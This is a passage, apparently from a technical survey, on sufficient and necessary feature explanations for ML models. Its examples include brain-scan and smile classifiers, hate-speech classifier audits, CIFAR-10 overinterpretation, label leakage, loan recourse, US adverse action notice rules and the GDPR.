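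Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, prove a similar result for necessary sets whose removal changes the class. It holds for *monotonic* classifiers, which here means that if part of a picture gets the same class as the whole, revealing more of the picture never changes that class. Image classifiers often aren't monotonic. In one photograph, a small group of pixels was enough for the class "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the class to "eft", a young newt.

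The seven-word film review from Watson and colleagues' tests has the same problem. The word "choose" alone kept the prediction negative, but replacing only "better" with the unknown-word token made it positive. So the sufficient set, {choose}, and the necessary set, {better}, have no words in common.

### Brain scans and smiles

Bharti, Yi and Sulam tested their objective on a classifier that detects bleeding in brain scans. They used 20 scans that the classifier had judged positive, from a collection of about 750,000 labelled by neuroradiologists. For each scan, they adjusted a mask in 1,000 small steps, using each pixel's average value as its replacement. They did this with α set to 1, 0 and 1/2, and penalised large or ragged masks.

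The test compared these masks with four standard methods: integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, Guided Grad-CAM and h-Shap. GradientSHAP estimates SHAP values from gradients, Guided Grad-CAM uses gradients inside the network, and h-Shap calculates Shapley values for regions of the image. Each method's scores ran from 0 to 1, and the test kept the pixels that scored above a cut-off.

Many of the standard methods found sufficient sets when the cut-off was below 0.1. Above that, only the masks optimised for sufficiency, alone or together with necessity, remained small and sufficient. None of the standard methods found necessary sets. The masks optimised for both properties (α = 1/2) were sufficient and necessary, but larger than those optimised for sufficiency alone.

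In the scans shown in the paper, the sufficient masks marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them. For one patient with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient mask marked only the left side. The necessary masks included at least part of every haemorrhage, because any left visible could have kept the score high. The necessary masks were almost identical to the masks for both properties, as expected from the theory when the necessary set contains the sufficient one.

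A doctor who saw only the sufficient mask could therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier had missed the other haemorrhages. The necessary mask shows more fully what the classifier responded to.

However, removing the "necessary" regions only lowered the score to the average scan's 0.64, which did not change the diagnosis. The definition can even reject a mask that does reverse the diagnosis. If removing a region lowered the score to 0.2, the necessity gap would be 0.44, and the region would fail at any tolerance below that. The finding that standard methods don't find necessary sets relies on this definition, and the comparison also favours masks optimised for it.

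The second image test used a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities with about 94 per cent accuracy. Bharti, Yi and Sulam trained a separate network to produce the masks, which is faster than optimising a new mask for every picture. In a comparison on 100 smiling faces, many standard methods again found sufficient sets but not necessary ones.

The sufficient masks marked only the smile. When an image generator redrew the rest of the face, the classifier still predicted a smile. But when the generator kept the rest of the face and redrew the mouth, it consistently drew another smile. The necessary masks also included the dimples and eyes. When the generator redrew all of these areas, half of the new faces had no smile, and the classifier's predictions matched the new faces.

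In this case, optimising for necessity alone produced masks that were also more sufficient than the masks trained for sufficiency, because the necessary masks were slightly larger and included the smile.

### Requiring the class to change

Kelly and Chockler use a stricter test, in which removing the selected pixels has to change the predicted class. They call a set *complete* if it passes this test and is also sufficient. Their search has three steps:

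1. Rank the pixels by their estimated influence on the classification.
2. Starting with the highest-ranked pixel, copy pixels one by one from the photograph onto a blank image, and delete the same pixels from a copy of the photograph.
3. Stop when the first image gets the original class with enough confidence and the second one does not.

This took about 6 seconds per picture for one common image classifier and 16 for another. The set may include pixels it doesn't need, because the search follows a fixed ranking. Finding an exact answer is co-NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

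The confidence requirement matters because a set of pixels can keep the classifier's label while losing most of the confidence. The classifier labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, and a very small set of pixels kept that label with a confidence of only 0.04. On average, a sufficient set took up about 4 per cent of the picture with Kelly and Chockler's ranking and 14 per cent with LIME's. Sets that also matched the original confidence took up more than half the picture with either ranking.

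An explanation that reports a feature as necessary should also include the class the model predicts without it. When the search removed the muzzle of a colobus monkey, the classifier labelled the picture as a guenon, another kind of monkey. The muzzle was therefore necessary for the classification "colobus" but not for "monkey".

### One probability for both

FANS (Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency) gives each set of features a single number. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, start from a formula for Pearl's probabilities:

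PNS = PN × P(A and B) + PS × P(not A and not B).

PNS is the probability that A is both necessary and sufficient for B. In the loan example, let A be having an income and B be approval. PN is 1 and PS is 3/4. Three of the eight applicants have an income and get the loan, and four have no income and don't get it. Weighting PN by the first share and PS by the second gives a PNS of 1 × 3/8 + 3/4 × 4/8 = 3/4, the same as Tian and Pearl's joint measure.

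In FANS, A is the replacement of the features in S with baseline values, and B is a noticeable change in the output. This swaps the usual meanings of PS and PN. PS measures whether replacing the features in S changes the prediction, which is normally a test of necessity. PN measures whether the prediction stays the same when those features are kept and others change, which is normally a test of sufficiency.

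FANS estimates PS in two stages:

1. In the *factual* stage, it selects inputs similar to the one being explained, favouring those whose output stays the same when baseline values replace features outside S.
2. In the *interventional* stage, it returns to the original versions of those inputs, replaces features in S instead, and counts how often the output changes.

To estimate PN, FANS first favours inputs whose output changes when it replaces features in S. It then replaces features outside S and counts how often the output stays the same. In each replacement, every feature in the group has a 50 per cent chance of taking its baseline value.

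Testing similar inputs helps when a test on the original input shows no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. It never uses a third feature, x₃. If all three features are 1 and the baseline is 0, replacing x₁ or x₃ changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. But for an input with x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.2, replacing x₁ changes the output. FANS can therefore give x₁ a positive score while x₃ stays at 0.

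Chen and colleagues tested FANS on three image datasets and three graph datasets. On Citeseer, a network of documents linked by citations, removing the features that FANS selected changed 76 per cent of predictions, compared with 52 per cent for the next-best method. Keeping only those features changed no predictions. On an artificial graph where the correct explanation was known, FANS recovered 58 per cent of it, less than the best method's 62 per cent.

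Chen and colleagues also ran FANS without each half of the formula. Keeping only the selected features preserved fewer predictions when the PS half was left out, and removing those features changed fewer predictions when the PN half was left out. They say the main limitation of FANS is that it relies on rules of thumb to decide which inputs are similar and how large a change in output must be to count.

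Other methods apply the same probability to different units. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) learns pairs of regions, one for the input values and one for the outputs, instead of selecting individual features.

### What a combined score hides

A single number makes explanations easy to rank, but it can hide which property an explanation lacks, just as the sum of a citation's two test results can. The two lenders from the SHAP example also show this. The applicant has an income and savings, and missing features are set to 0.

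| For either feature alone | Lender requiring both | Lender accepting either |
|---|---|---|
| Does keeping only this feature preserve the approval? | No | Yes |
| Does removing only this feature reverse the approval? | Yes | No |
| Weighted objective at α = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that both answers are yes | 0 | 0 |

The weighted objective has the same value for both lenders because a perfect result on one measure offsets a complete failure on the other. The objective is closely related to the Shapley value, which has the same problem. Bharti, Yi and Sulam proved that when the weights are equal, a low objective guarantees a high Shapley value for S in a game whose only two players are S and the remaining features.

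The last row is the joint probability as *Beyond Sufficiency* defines it. A feature scores 0 if it fails either test, so a feature that is necessary but not sufficient gets the same score as one that is neither. Under the original loan rule, with missing features again set to 0, income and savings both score 0, although the applicant would lose the loan without an income and keep it without savings.

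Chen and colleagues use fire as an example to argue for combining sufficiency and necessity. Fuel, oxygen and heat are sufficient for burning, but so are fuel, oxygen, heat and a shop running out of ice cream, and a sufficiency score alone doesn't penalise the irrelevant addition. A necessity score alone can't distinguish oxygen from all three causes together, because there is no fire without oxygen.

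This justifies measuring both properties but not merging them. The set that includes the ice cream is still both sufficient and necessary, so the joint probability doesn't exclude it either. Requiring the set to be minimal, as LENS does, would exclude it.

Separate scores are most useful when explanations tie on one measure. *Beyond Sufficiency* compares three explanations for one recording in an epilepsy dataset, each of which selects half of the recording. All three were highly sufficient. Removing the selected half lowered the model's confidence by 0.001 for the first, 0.514 for the second and 0.740 for the third. The first was almost entirely redundant, which a user couldn't tell from its sufficiency score.

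Balkır and colleagues' method for text classifiers gives each word two scores. The weighted objective and FANS could also report two scores with little extra computation, since both calculate the two parts before combining them. For a brain scan, a useful report would give the classifier's original score, its score with only the marked regions, its score without them, and the 0.64 for the average scan. A doctor could then see that removing the regions took away their evidence without reversing the diagnosis.

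## Checking whether a model relies on the wrong features

Auditors need separate scores for sufficiency and necessity because each can expose a different fault. A model may react to a feature that should never be enough for its prediction. Carter and colleagues mention a cancer detector that relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs when dermatologists already suspected cancer. An auditor could expose this with a sufficiency test, by showing the model a ruler without a lesion. A model may also ignore a feature that its prediction should require. To test necessity, the auditor would remove the lesion and check whether the model still predicts cancer.

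### Hate speech about women and Muslims

In the sentence "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for a hate-speech classifier but not sufficient. It should be necessary because hate speech targets a protected group, which is why "I hate oranges" doesn't count. It should not be sufficient because people can mention women without hating them. In 2022, Balkır and colleagues measured both properties for each word of a flagged sentence:

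1. Hide a random selection of the words.
2. Have a language model fill the gaps with new words.
3. Run the classifier on each new version.
4. For the necessity of a word, take the versions that replaced it, and calculate the share that the classifier no longer flags.
5. For its sufficiency, take the versions that kept it and replaced other words, and calculate the share that the classifier still flags.

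Each score uses about 100 versions per word. The necessity score gives more weight to versions with fewer replaced words, so a version with three replacements counts a third as much as a version with one.

The language model that fills the gaps was trained on about 130,000 texts that people had labelled as harmless. If its training had included hateful texts, the word "Muslims" might have led it to generate hateful replacements. The classifier would then have been right to flag the new sentence, and "Muslims" would have looked sufficient because of the hateful text around it.

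For one classifier, the word "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 in "These women disgust me so much" but only 0.20 in "These Muslims disgust me so much". The classifier usually kept flagging the sentence about Muslims even when "disgust" was gone.

Balkır and colleagues trained two BERT-based classifiers on each of three datasets (Founta, Davidson and Vidgen), one to detect hate speech and one to detect abusive language in general. They calculated the scores on openly hateful sentences from the HateCheck test suite, then counted how often each classifier flagged HateCheck sentences that were not hate speech.

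| Classifier | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged | Necessity of "Muslims" | Abuse of individuals flagged | Abuse of objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.81 | 78% | 0.89 | 15% | 5% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.82 | 78% | 0.65 | 72% | 37% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.74 | 78% | 0.91 | 18% | 2% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.41 | 22% | 0.83 | 28% | 14% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.88 | 82% | 0.97 | 0% | 0% |
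| Vidgen, abuse | 0.88 | 96% | 0.82 | 61% | 0% |

The five classifiers for which "Muslims" was highly sufficient flagged at least 78 per cent of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims, such as "Muslims are great". Each of the six classifiers has one sufficiency score for Muslims and one for women. Sorting these 12 scores from lowest to highest puts the error rates in the same order, except for one neighbouring pair that is swapped.

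The two measurements match closely in part because they are nearly the same test. Keeping "Muslims" and filling the rest of the sentence with harmless text produces something much like a neutral sentence about Muslims. This similarity is a good reason to use sufficiency to look for this fault, and it lets an auditor do so without a ready-made collection of neutral sentences.

Necessity corresponds less closely to the errors. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both groups and flagged the most abuse of individuals and objects, including sentences like "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity and flagged almost none. But the two classifiers in between had nearly equal necessity, 0.82 and 0.83, and flagged 61 and 28 per cent of the abuse of individuals. Whether these are errors also depends on the classifier's purpose. A classifier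 for abuse in general should flag "I will hurt you", but no classifier should flag the sentence about cauliflower.

SHAP, which mixes the two properties, gave "Muslims" nearly the same score in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers:

| | Founta, abuse | Davidson, abuse |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP score | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Sufficiency | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Necessity | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged | 78% | 22% |

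An auditor who saw only the SHAP scores would have judged the two classifiers about equally biased against Muslims. This was SHAP's worst case in the experiment, since its highest scores mostly went with high error rates. LIME did worse, giving "Muslims" an average score just below zero in the Davidson hate classifier, even though that classifier flagged 78 per cent of the harmless sentences about Muslims.

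Balkır and colleagues also tried a faster version that replaces each hidden word with a mask token. The sufficiency scores hardly changed, but the necessity scores fell, in one case from 0.54 to 0.19. The classifiers still ranked in much the same order. Necessity scores are therefore useful for comparing classifiers tested in the same way, but whether a classifier passes a fixed mark such as 0.5 would depend on the replacement method.

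### Newer moderation models

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested several large language models as moderators on comments that people had judged harmless. GPT-4o wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive terms than of those without. Even so, about half of its false positives contained no offensive terms, because most harmless comments contain none. An audit that tested only a list of offensive words would miss these errors.

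Wang and colleagues then added short cues about a topic before harmless comments, and the models' false-positive rates changed. This is close to testing sufficiency in Pearl's sense, which means adding a feature where it was absent and checking whether the outcome follows. Asking the models for their reasons was less informative. One GPT model's explanation for flagging "Can you read?" was that the writer probably wanted to belittle someone, which could apply to almost any short question.

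Errors also still differ between groups. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, had GPT-5-mini label about 7,800 texts written by language models and compared its labels with those of people. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. It was 0.96 for texts about Christians but 0.75 for texts about Asian people. Overall, the most common disagreement was that GPT-5-mini labelled a text as hateful and people did not. These figures can help an auditor decide what to examine, but finding the words that cause the errors would take a test like that of Balkır and colleagues.

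### Five per cent of a photograph

The image experiment by Carter and colleagues, released in 2020 and published in 2021, tested only sufficiency. It used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, ships and birds. For each photograph, the sufficient-input-subset procedure masked the least useful pixels first. Carter and colleagues kept the last 5 per cent of pixels remaining, about 51, and replaced the rest with the average colour.

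| Accuracy | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, full photographs | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Original model, selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Original model, random 5% of pixels | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| New model trained and tested on selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| New model trained and tested on random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

All three networks were almost as accurate with the selected pixels as with the whole photograph, and on average slightly more confident. Four people classified 100 of these reduced pictures and got only 19.2 per cent right, when guessing would get 10 per cent. They got 40 per cent right when shown 30 per cent of the pixels, and 68 per cent right when shown half. People classify about 94 per cent of full photographs correctly.

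Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a model treats meaningless parts of an image as strong evidence for a class. They found it in larger photographs too. For a picture of a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mostly on the plate and the table behind it. For a picture of a traffic light, they were in the sky, and relying on those pixels would be worrying in a self-driving car.

One objection is that the search might have found out-of-distribution inputs that happen to get a confident answer. The random pixels don't rule this out, because they weren't chosen to make the model confident.

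Carter and colleagues answered by training new networks on only the reduced photographs, so the missing pixels were no longer unusual. The new networks were about as accurate on reduced test photographs as the originals were on full ones. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, which hold for photographs the networks haven't seen.

### When the choice of pixels gives away the answer

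This reply has a weakness, because the *choice* of pixels can reveal the class even if their colours do not. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) illustrate this in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* with a model that distinguishes pneumonia from a cold. Suppose an explanation method selects the patient's height whenever pneumonia is likely, and hair colour otherwise. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but anyone who knows the method can make the diagnosis by checking which feature it selected. Researchers call this *label encoding* or *label leakage*.

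*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined a method that trains one network to select pixels and another to predict the class from them. The method selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the second network predicted the digit correctly 96 per cent of the time. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits that well. Without anyone intending it, training had in effect produced a code in which the pixel's position stood for the digit.

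Ordinary attribution methods can also leak the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which record where the important pixels are but not their colours. The network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for one given full photographs. One reason is that a mask can trace an object's outline. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) confirms that the shape of a masked object helps image models predict its class.

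Puli and colleagues define encoding precisely. Let S be the selected features, a their values and y the class. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(y, given that S has the values a and the method selected S) ≠ P(y, given that S has the values a).

Consider again the lender that requires savings from employees and a guarantor from everyone else. Suppose the explanation contains only savings for employees and only the guarantor for everyone else. If all eight combinations of features are equally common, an applicant with savings has a 3/4 chance of approval. But if that applicant's explanation contains savings, the applicant must be an employee, and approval is certain. The extra information comes from employment, which the explanation leaves out and a strictly sufficient set would have to include.

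Some of the results from Carter and colleagues look like encoding. They also trained each type of network on pixels that another type had selected:

| Pixels selected by | Its accuracy on full photographs | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

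The accuracy of a new network depends mainly on which network selected the pixels. ResNet20 gets 94.9 per cent right with 5 per cent of the pixels if ResNet18 selected them, but 92.5 per cent with the whole photograph. Carter and colleagues take these results as evidence that the patterns are valid for any type of network. But if the selection encodes ResNet18's decision, ResNet20 could learn to recover that decision, which would explain why it can do better with less of the photograph. A good selection might also help by removing distracting pixels, so the higher accuracy doesn't prove encoding.

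Another of their results suggests that the selection is specific to one network. Networks trained on full photographs, which could not have learned a code, did poorly on photographs reduced to the pixels selected for another network. One ResNet18 classified 94.8 per cent of its own reduced photographs correctly, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified 25.8 per cent of them correctly.

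As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels that supported the class the network had predicted rather than the true class, so the selection couldn't reveal the right answer for photographs that the network got wrong. But the prediction is right about 95 per cent of the time, so a selection that reveals the prediction usually reveals the true class too. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation based on the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is.

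The original networks' accuracy on their own selected pixels doesn't have this problem, because they were never trained on selected pixels, but the objection about strange inputs still applies. Jethani and colleagues propose a test, EVAL-X, that addresses both. It trains an evaluating network on images with randomly chosen pixels hidden, then tests it on the selected pixels. Images with missing pixels are therefore not strange inputs for this network, and it can't have learned a code because none of the selections it trained on depended on the class. Carter and colleagues also trained networks on random pixels, but they report testing them only on random pixels and full photographs.

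Puli and colleagues proved that ROAR, the test that removes pixels and retrains, can give its best score to an explanation that encodes. EVAL-X gives its best score only to explanations that don't. But if explanations must be short, it's possible that none can reach that score, and EVAL-X can then rank one that encodes above one that doesn't. Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, also accounts for how much the selection of features reveals about the label beyond what their values reveal. They used it on a large language model's explanations of film reviews, which encoded the label even though they had prompted the model to avoid this.

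### Newer image models

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for small sufficient sets of pixels in 1,000 photographs for each of 15 image models, some with about a billion parameters. The larger models generally needed less of the picture. The sets covered an average of 5 per cent of the picture for EVA Giant, 10 to 16 per cent for three vision transformers and 23 to 25 per cent for three older Inception models.

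Kelly and colleagues suspect that very small sets are a sign of overfitting. But the sets their search finds almost always overlap the object, unlike the pixels in the sky and on the table. A model that recognises a peacock from a small part of the bird isn't necessarily faulty, so an auditor has to look at what the pixels show. The best model of each type mistook a grey fox for a hyena in one photograph, and none of their sufficient sets included the fox's distinctive black-striped tail.

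The size of a set also depends on the search. For Inception v3, Carter and colleagues needed 9 per cent of the picture to keep the model at least 90 per cent confident. Kelly and colleagues needed 24 per cent to meet the easier requirement of keeping the same class. The two studies used different photographs and different searches, one of which picks out scattered pixels while the other starts from large blocks. Size is also not a reliable sign of a mistake, since Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified photographs and Kelly and colleagues found slightly larger ones.

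The models also rely on different parts of the same picture. The average overlap between the best models of each type was only 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) similarly found that a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt model often had different sufficient regions, even when those regions preserved the models' outputs about equally well. An auditor therefore learns little about a replacement model by checking the original, even if both are equally accurate.

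### Why "not necessary" does not clear a model

If the sky and the traffic light are each enough for a model to predict "traffic light", an auditor who tests only necessity would conclude that the model doesn't rely on the sky, even though it would predict "traffic light" from the sky alone.

The same problem arises when auditors look for discrimination. Suppose a lender receives applications from 100 members of an ethnic minority and 100 other people. Ninety of the minority applicants and ten of the others live in the northern district. The lender's model refuses anyone who belongs to the minority *or* lives in the north. After a complaint, the lender deletes the ethnicity field, and the new model refuses anyone who lives in the north.

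| | Model with the ethnicity field | Model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants refused | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other applicants refused | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Minority refusals reversed by changing ethnicity alone | 10 of 100 | 0 of 90 |
| Minority refusals reversed by changing district alone | 0 of 100 | 90 of 90 |
| Minority refusals reversed by changing both | 100 of 100 | 90 of 90 |

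With the field in place, changing an applicant's ethnicity reverses only 10 of the 100 refusals, because the other 90 people live in the north and the model would refuse them anyway. Ethnicity therefore looks unnecessary for most of these decisions, even though it is enough on its own to make the model refuse any minority applicant, wherever they live. A sufficiency test detects this because the model refuses the applicant every time when ethnicity stays the same and the district varies.

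Deleting the field makes ethnicity unnecessary for every decision, but the model still refuses 90 per cent of minority applicants and 10 per cent of the others. The district is now a *proxy*, a feature that carries much the same information as the deleted one. The sufficiency test can miss this too, because if the auditor draws the district independently of ethnicity, half of the draws are in the north and the model refuses half of the altered applications in each group.

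Conditional draws do reveal the difference. If the auditor keeps the applicant's ethnicity and draws a district from people of the same ethnicity, the model refuses 90 per cent of the altered minority applications and 10 per cent of the others. To find which feature produces the difference, the auditor can change only the district. This reverses all 90 refusals.

In a real model, the proxy may be a combination of features, such as district, first name and occupation, each of which looks unnecessary by itself. An auditor who tests them one at a time would find nothing, and so should also change suspected proxies together with the protected attribute, and compare the result with the effect of changing random groups of features of the same size.

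## Telling a person what would change a decision

An auditor can run a model thousands of times, but a refused loan applicant usually has only the lender's letter. The applicant may want to know why the lender refused and what to do next. A useful answer about what to do next offers *recourse*, a change the applicant can make that would get the loan approved.

### A refusal with three features

Suppose a lender gives points for payment history, income and loan size, and approves applications that total at least 100. A €5,000 loan earns 70 points, and each additional €1,000 reduces that by 2. One applicant asks for €25,000 and gets 30 points for loan size and 65 in total.

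| Feature | Applicant's points | Average points | Maximum points | Shapley value | Total with the maximum for this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 35 | 40 | −25 | 95 (refuse) |
| Income | 25 | 35 | 45 | −10 | 85 (refuse) |
| Loan size | 30 | 33 | 70 | −3 | 105 (approve) |

When a model adds up points and the stand-ins are independent draws from all applicants, a feature's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average. Payment history therefore has by far the largest Shapley value, but even a perfect history would leave the total at 95. Loan size has the smallest, yet it is the only feature that can reverse the refusal by itself. The lender would have approved a loan of €7,500, which earns 65 points.

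The scores compare this applicant with the average one, who also asks for a large loan, so the loan size gets a low score. But whether the applicant can reverse the decision depends on how far each feature can still change. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues similarly found in real credit data that changing only a top-ranked feature often failed to reverse the prediction.

The minimal sufficient sets for the refusal are {payment history, loan size} and {income, loan size}. The first set shows that no income would have been high enough with this history and this loan, so the applicant doesn't need to look for a better-paid job for this purpose. But it doesn't show which of the two features to change, or by how much. An applicant who improved only their payment history would be refused again, because their income and loan size are sufficient for a refusal.

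The minimal necessary sets are {loan size} and {payment history, income}. Changing the features in either set enough can reverse the refusal, and an altered application shows how much change is enough. The applicant could ask for €7,500, or reach the average of 35 points for both payment history and income.

The easiest change depends on the person. Someone who needs €25,000 to buy a van can't do much with a loan of €7,500, so the order of preference that Watson and colleagues ask users to set need not put the smallest change first.

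### Changing the form and changing the circumstances

A counterfactual search changes the values on a form, but the applicant has to change the circumstances behind them. Some of these circumstances can't change, and others change only slowly or in one direction. A search can account for this by fixing place of birth, letting age only increase, and limiting how much income can grow.

Features can affect one another. Suppose the lender also gives points for time in the current job. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job gains points for income but loses points for time in the job, and the total may fall. The advice to earn more was correct only if everything else stayed the same.

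The lender may also replace the model before the applicant returns. Counterfactual searches look for small changes, so they tend to stop just past the threshold. If the lender has raised the threshold from 100 to 102 by the time the applicant asks for €7,500, the model will reject the application again. The lender could recommend a slightly larger change as a safety margin, or promise to honour its advice until a stated date.

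Watson and colleagues show how much the links between features can matter, using one applicant from the German credit data. He is 23, has a skilled job, free housing and little savings, and wants a 45-month loan for a radio or television. They searched for changes that would reverse the decision to refuse him, once treating the features as independent and once using a causal model in which changing one feature also changes those that depend on it.

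| Independent features | Cost | With a causal model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled job | 1 | Age 24 | 0.07 |
| Checking account "N/A" | 1 | Female | 1 |
| Loan over 30 months | 1.25 | Highly skilled job | 1 |
| Age 34 and savings "N/A" | 1.84 | Rented housing | 1 |
| Age 65 and own home | 4.23 | Savings "N/A" | 1 |

The highly skilled job is the only change that appears on both lists in the same form. With independent features, getting older helps only when combined with another change, and only after 11 years or more. With the causal model, age is on the list by itself and one more year is enough, because age can also affect features such as housing and savings.

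The costs fit a rule of 1 per changed category and about 0.08 per year of age. The causal version apparently adds nothing for changes that follow from the first one, which partly explains why its lowest cost is so small. That is reasonable if those changes do happen by themselves.

The example doesn't show that waiting a year would have got this man a loan. Watson and colleagues assumed the causal model for illustration, and they set the threshold for sufficiency at 0, so a change could be listed however small its chance of success. Several of the listed changes are also useless as advice. He can't decide to be 65, and changing his checking account entry to "N/A" would mostly change the form, not his finances.

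### When similar applicants get opposite advice

Recourse can also conflict with the goal of giving similar applicants similar explanations. Suppose a lender's model approves loans of up to 24 months or at least 60 months and refuses everything in between. Its score for a term of t months is |t − 42| − 18, and it approves scores of 0 or more. Applicants can change the term by at most 20 months.

Someone who asks for 39 months can get approval only with a shorter term, and someone who asks for 45 months only with a longer one. Between 40 and 44 months, either change would work. Suppose an attribution is negative when the applicant should shorten the term and positive when they should lengthen it. If the attribution changes gradually with the term, it has to pass through 0 somewhere between 40 and 44 months. An applicant at that point gets no advice, although either change would work. If the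 attribution never equals 0, it has to jump from negative to positive, and two applicants whose terms differ by a day get opposite advice.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that this conflict is general. They call an attribution φ *recourse sensitive* if

φ(x) = α(y − x), for some α > 0,

where x is the person's input and y is an input that the person can reach and that gives a good enough result. This must hold whenever such a y exists. The attribution only has to point in a direction that works, and its length doesn't matter. It is *robust* if it is a continuous function of x, which rules out jumps. The theorem makes four assumptions:

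- The person's satisfaction depends only on the model's output before and after the change.
- Some change in the output would satisfy a person who is not satisfied already.
- People can move up to a fixed distance. They may do so freely, by changing at most k features, or only in certain directions.
- The possible inputs include a straight line longer than that distance, along which people are allowed to move.

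Under these assumptions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust. This also applies to counterfactual explanations, since the difference between the altered input and the original is an attribution. Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the proof with a simple model, f(x) = x², where someone at 0 who wants a higher output can move in either direction. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the input, gives 0 at that point.

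They also tested several methods on a program that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. Both of the rejected pictures they show would have been accepted with a darker background. For one picture, the gradient methods and one version of LIME indicated this change. For the other, every method, including SHAP, gave all the pixels the same value, so none showed what to change.

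The theorem proves only that the conflict arises for some models. Fokkema and colleagues also prove that counterfactuals can have both properties if people can change any feature and the approved inputs form a *convex* region, meaning that any input on a straight line between two approved ones is also approved. The nearest approved input is then unique and changes gradually as the applicant's features change. A lender that approves whenever a weighted sum of the features passes a threshold meets the convexity condition. The lender with the two ranges of loan terms doesn't, because it approves terms of 24 and 60 months but rejects 42. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks.

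Where the two properties conflict, they prioritize recourse, which seems right for someone who needs a loan. They also suggest reporting a set of directions instead of one. The lender could then tell everyone who asks for 40 to 44 months that either a shorter or a longer term would work. With more features, though, the full set can be too long for a letter.

### Reasons in US credit notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the act's 1976 legislative history, which mentions reasons such as a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and too much existing debt. Regulation B, which implements the act, calls for the specific "principal reasons".

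Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. No fixed number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without stating that it was too short.

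When a lender uses a scoring system, the commentary accepts two methods of choosing the reasons, and any other method that gives substantially similar results. The two methods select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. The first uses the average for all applicants, and the second uses the average for only those who barely passed. To apply the second method to the applicant who asked for €25,000, suppose that people who barely passed average 25 points for payment history, 32 for income and 44 for loan size.

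| Feature | Points below the average for all applicants | Points below the average for those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 25 | 15 |
| Income | 10 | 7 |
| Loan size | 3 | 14 |

For a lender that adds up points, these shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed, and the two methods differ only in their reference distribution. A letter with two reasons would list payment history and income under one method, and payment history and loan size under the other. Only the second letter would include loan size, the feature that could have reversed the refusal, and the lender wouldn't have to say that a smaller loan would have helped.

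Principal reasons therefore need not be sufficient or necessary. Automatic refusals are an exception. If a lender refuses everyone with a bankruptcy on record, for example, it must disclose the bankruptcy, which was sufficient for the refusal. The bankruptcy may not have been necessary, because the applicant might also have had too few points.

Regulation B comes closest to counterfactual advice when a lender makes a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan. The lender has agreed to accept this change, unlike one found by a counterfactual search. But under the commentary, the lender doesn't have to keep the offer open for any particular length of time.

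### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The leading European case began when a mobile operator refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

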